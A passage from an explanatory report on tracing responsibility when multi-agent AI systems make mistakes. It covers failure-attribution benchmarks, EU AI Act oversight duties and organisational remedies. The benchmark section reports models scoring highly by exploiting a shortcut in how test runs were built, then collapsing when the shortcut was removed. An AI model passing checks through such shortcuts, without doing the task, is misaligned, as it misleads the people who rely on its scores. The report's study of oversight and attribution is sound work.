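The label also depends on the rule for choosing it. Who&When's rule attributes the rounding mistake to the product manager's request, or to the lead agent's plan if only agents count. Chen and colleagues instead hold that an error remains recoverable as long as some later party has the job of catching it. On their view, the fault would be the reviewing agent's if the company had told it to compare code with the original request, but would stay with the lead agent if nobody had that job. So even finding the technical cause of an error requires knowing who had which duty.

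Some failures have no decisive error. Suppose the same change also used a wrong exchange rate because of a separate mistake. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave customers paying the wrong total. Neither mistake is therefore decisive under Liao and colleagues' version of the definition, in which the rest of the run simply continues after the correction.

Experts also disagree about which steps cause a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one specialist. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and it ranks steps by how many people blame them. Models did far better than chance at attributing failures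 when measured against these rankings. It would probably be more honest for the company to give a ranked list than one name, since one engineer might blame the request, another the plan and a third the tests.

High scores on newer benchmarks need some caution. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied runs into which researchers had inserted an error. In one set, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, scored 58.8%. Models trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests because scores on them are nearly saturated, and shortcuts like this may partly explain those high scores.

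On another benchmark, the task was to name all the faulty agents. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. The two differed clearly only in the share of exactly correct answers, which was 1.5% for blaming every agent and 20.7% for GPT-4.1. A company that buys a tool for finding faulty agents should test it on faults whose causes its engineers have already identified.

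### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The release function of an ordinary online shop would probably not count as high-risk, but the law illustrates what regulators expect from the people in charge.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people with this job must be able to:

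- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely

A second duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

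Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start dates at 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product-safety laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Most systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

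The law requires overseers to be natural persons, meaning humans rather than companies, but it doesn't require the deployer to publish their names. The deployer can also decide how to organise the work. If the approving engineer and the on-call engineer both oversee the release agent, Article 14 doesn't specify which of them decides when they disagree. It sets a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control.

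The requirement for "support" could help an overloaded reviewer, because someone with 50 hours of reviews in a 40-hour week arguably doesn't have the necessary support. But the text doesn't limit workload. A company could train the engineer, give her a stop button and warn her about relying too much on the agent, and still send her more changes than she can read.

### Comparing the remedies

Companies have several ways to make responsibility clearer, and each answers a different question about the rounding mistake:

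| Remedy | What it can trace | What it can't trace |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for payment changes | Who must explain and correct the fault | Which step caused it |
| Records of decisions | What each party received, did and approved | What people meant but never wrote down |
| Scoped authority | Which agents could have made the change | A mistake made within an agent's permissions |
| Liability for the company | Who must compensate the customer | Anything that happened inside the company |

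Naming an owner does the most to prevent the next fault, because it gives someone the duty that was missing. The product manager is a sensible choice because she knows what customers should pay, but she needs the power to hold a payment change and enough time to look at the sample orders. Without those, she would only replace the engineer as the crumple zone, taking the blame for faults she had little power to prevent.

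Records are the easiest remedy to add, but also the easiest to overrate. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records its activity, but only 6 clearly described where somebody can intervene. Four clearly described an independent check of the result, two described how to undo harm, and one described how an affected person could challenge a decision. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, so the counts don't show how common such controls are. Their main argument still holds, because a log is only evidence, and accountability also needs somebody who can question a decision and require a correction.

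Scoped authority, which limits what each agent may do or delegate, shortens an investigation. If only one coding agent may edit the payment code, the company knows which agent made the edit. But this limit wouldn't have prevented the rounding mistake, because the agent had permission to write that code.

Liability is the only one of the four that helps customers directly, because they don't have to find out which agent misread a plan. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

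Liability also gives the company a reason to find the cause, but sometimes a weak one. Refunding 300 customers who each paid one unit too much costs 300 units, which may be less than paying an engineer for the four hours it takes to trace the fault. The company might then refund everyone and leave the lead agent to misread the next request. It could instead charge refunds to the budget of the manager who sets the risk threshold. That would give the manager a good reason to ask about unread changes, but also a reason to undercount complaints, so someone else should count them.
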